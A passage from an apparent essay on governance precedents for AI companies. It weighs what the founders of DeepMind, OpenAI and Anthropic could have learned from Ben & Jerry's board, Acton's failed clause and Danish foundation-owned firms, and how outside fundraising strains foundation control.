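People making these deals could have known only some of this in advance. In 2014, DeepMind's founders would have found Ben & Jerry's encouraging, because its board had worked for almost 14 years, although a careful lawyer could have spotted the weak enforcement clause. OpenAI's founders could have read Thomsen's early studies when they chose a nonprofit in 2015. By the time Anthropic's first trustees took office in 2023, Acton had described his failed clause and Unilever had overridden the Ben & Jerry's board over Israel.

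These precedents offer little guidance on raising money on the scale AI companies need. Danish foundation-owned companies borrow little and grow mostly from their own profits, so their foundations seldom need investors to accept their control. OpenAI and Anthropic still rely on raising very large sums from outsiders. Shares with extra votes can preserve a foundation's majority through such fundraising, but investors can refuse to buy unless the foundation gives up some of its power.
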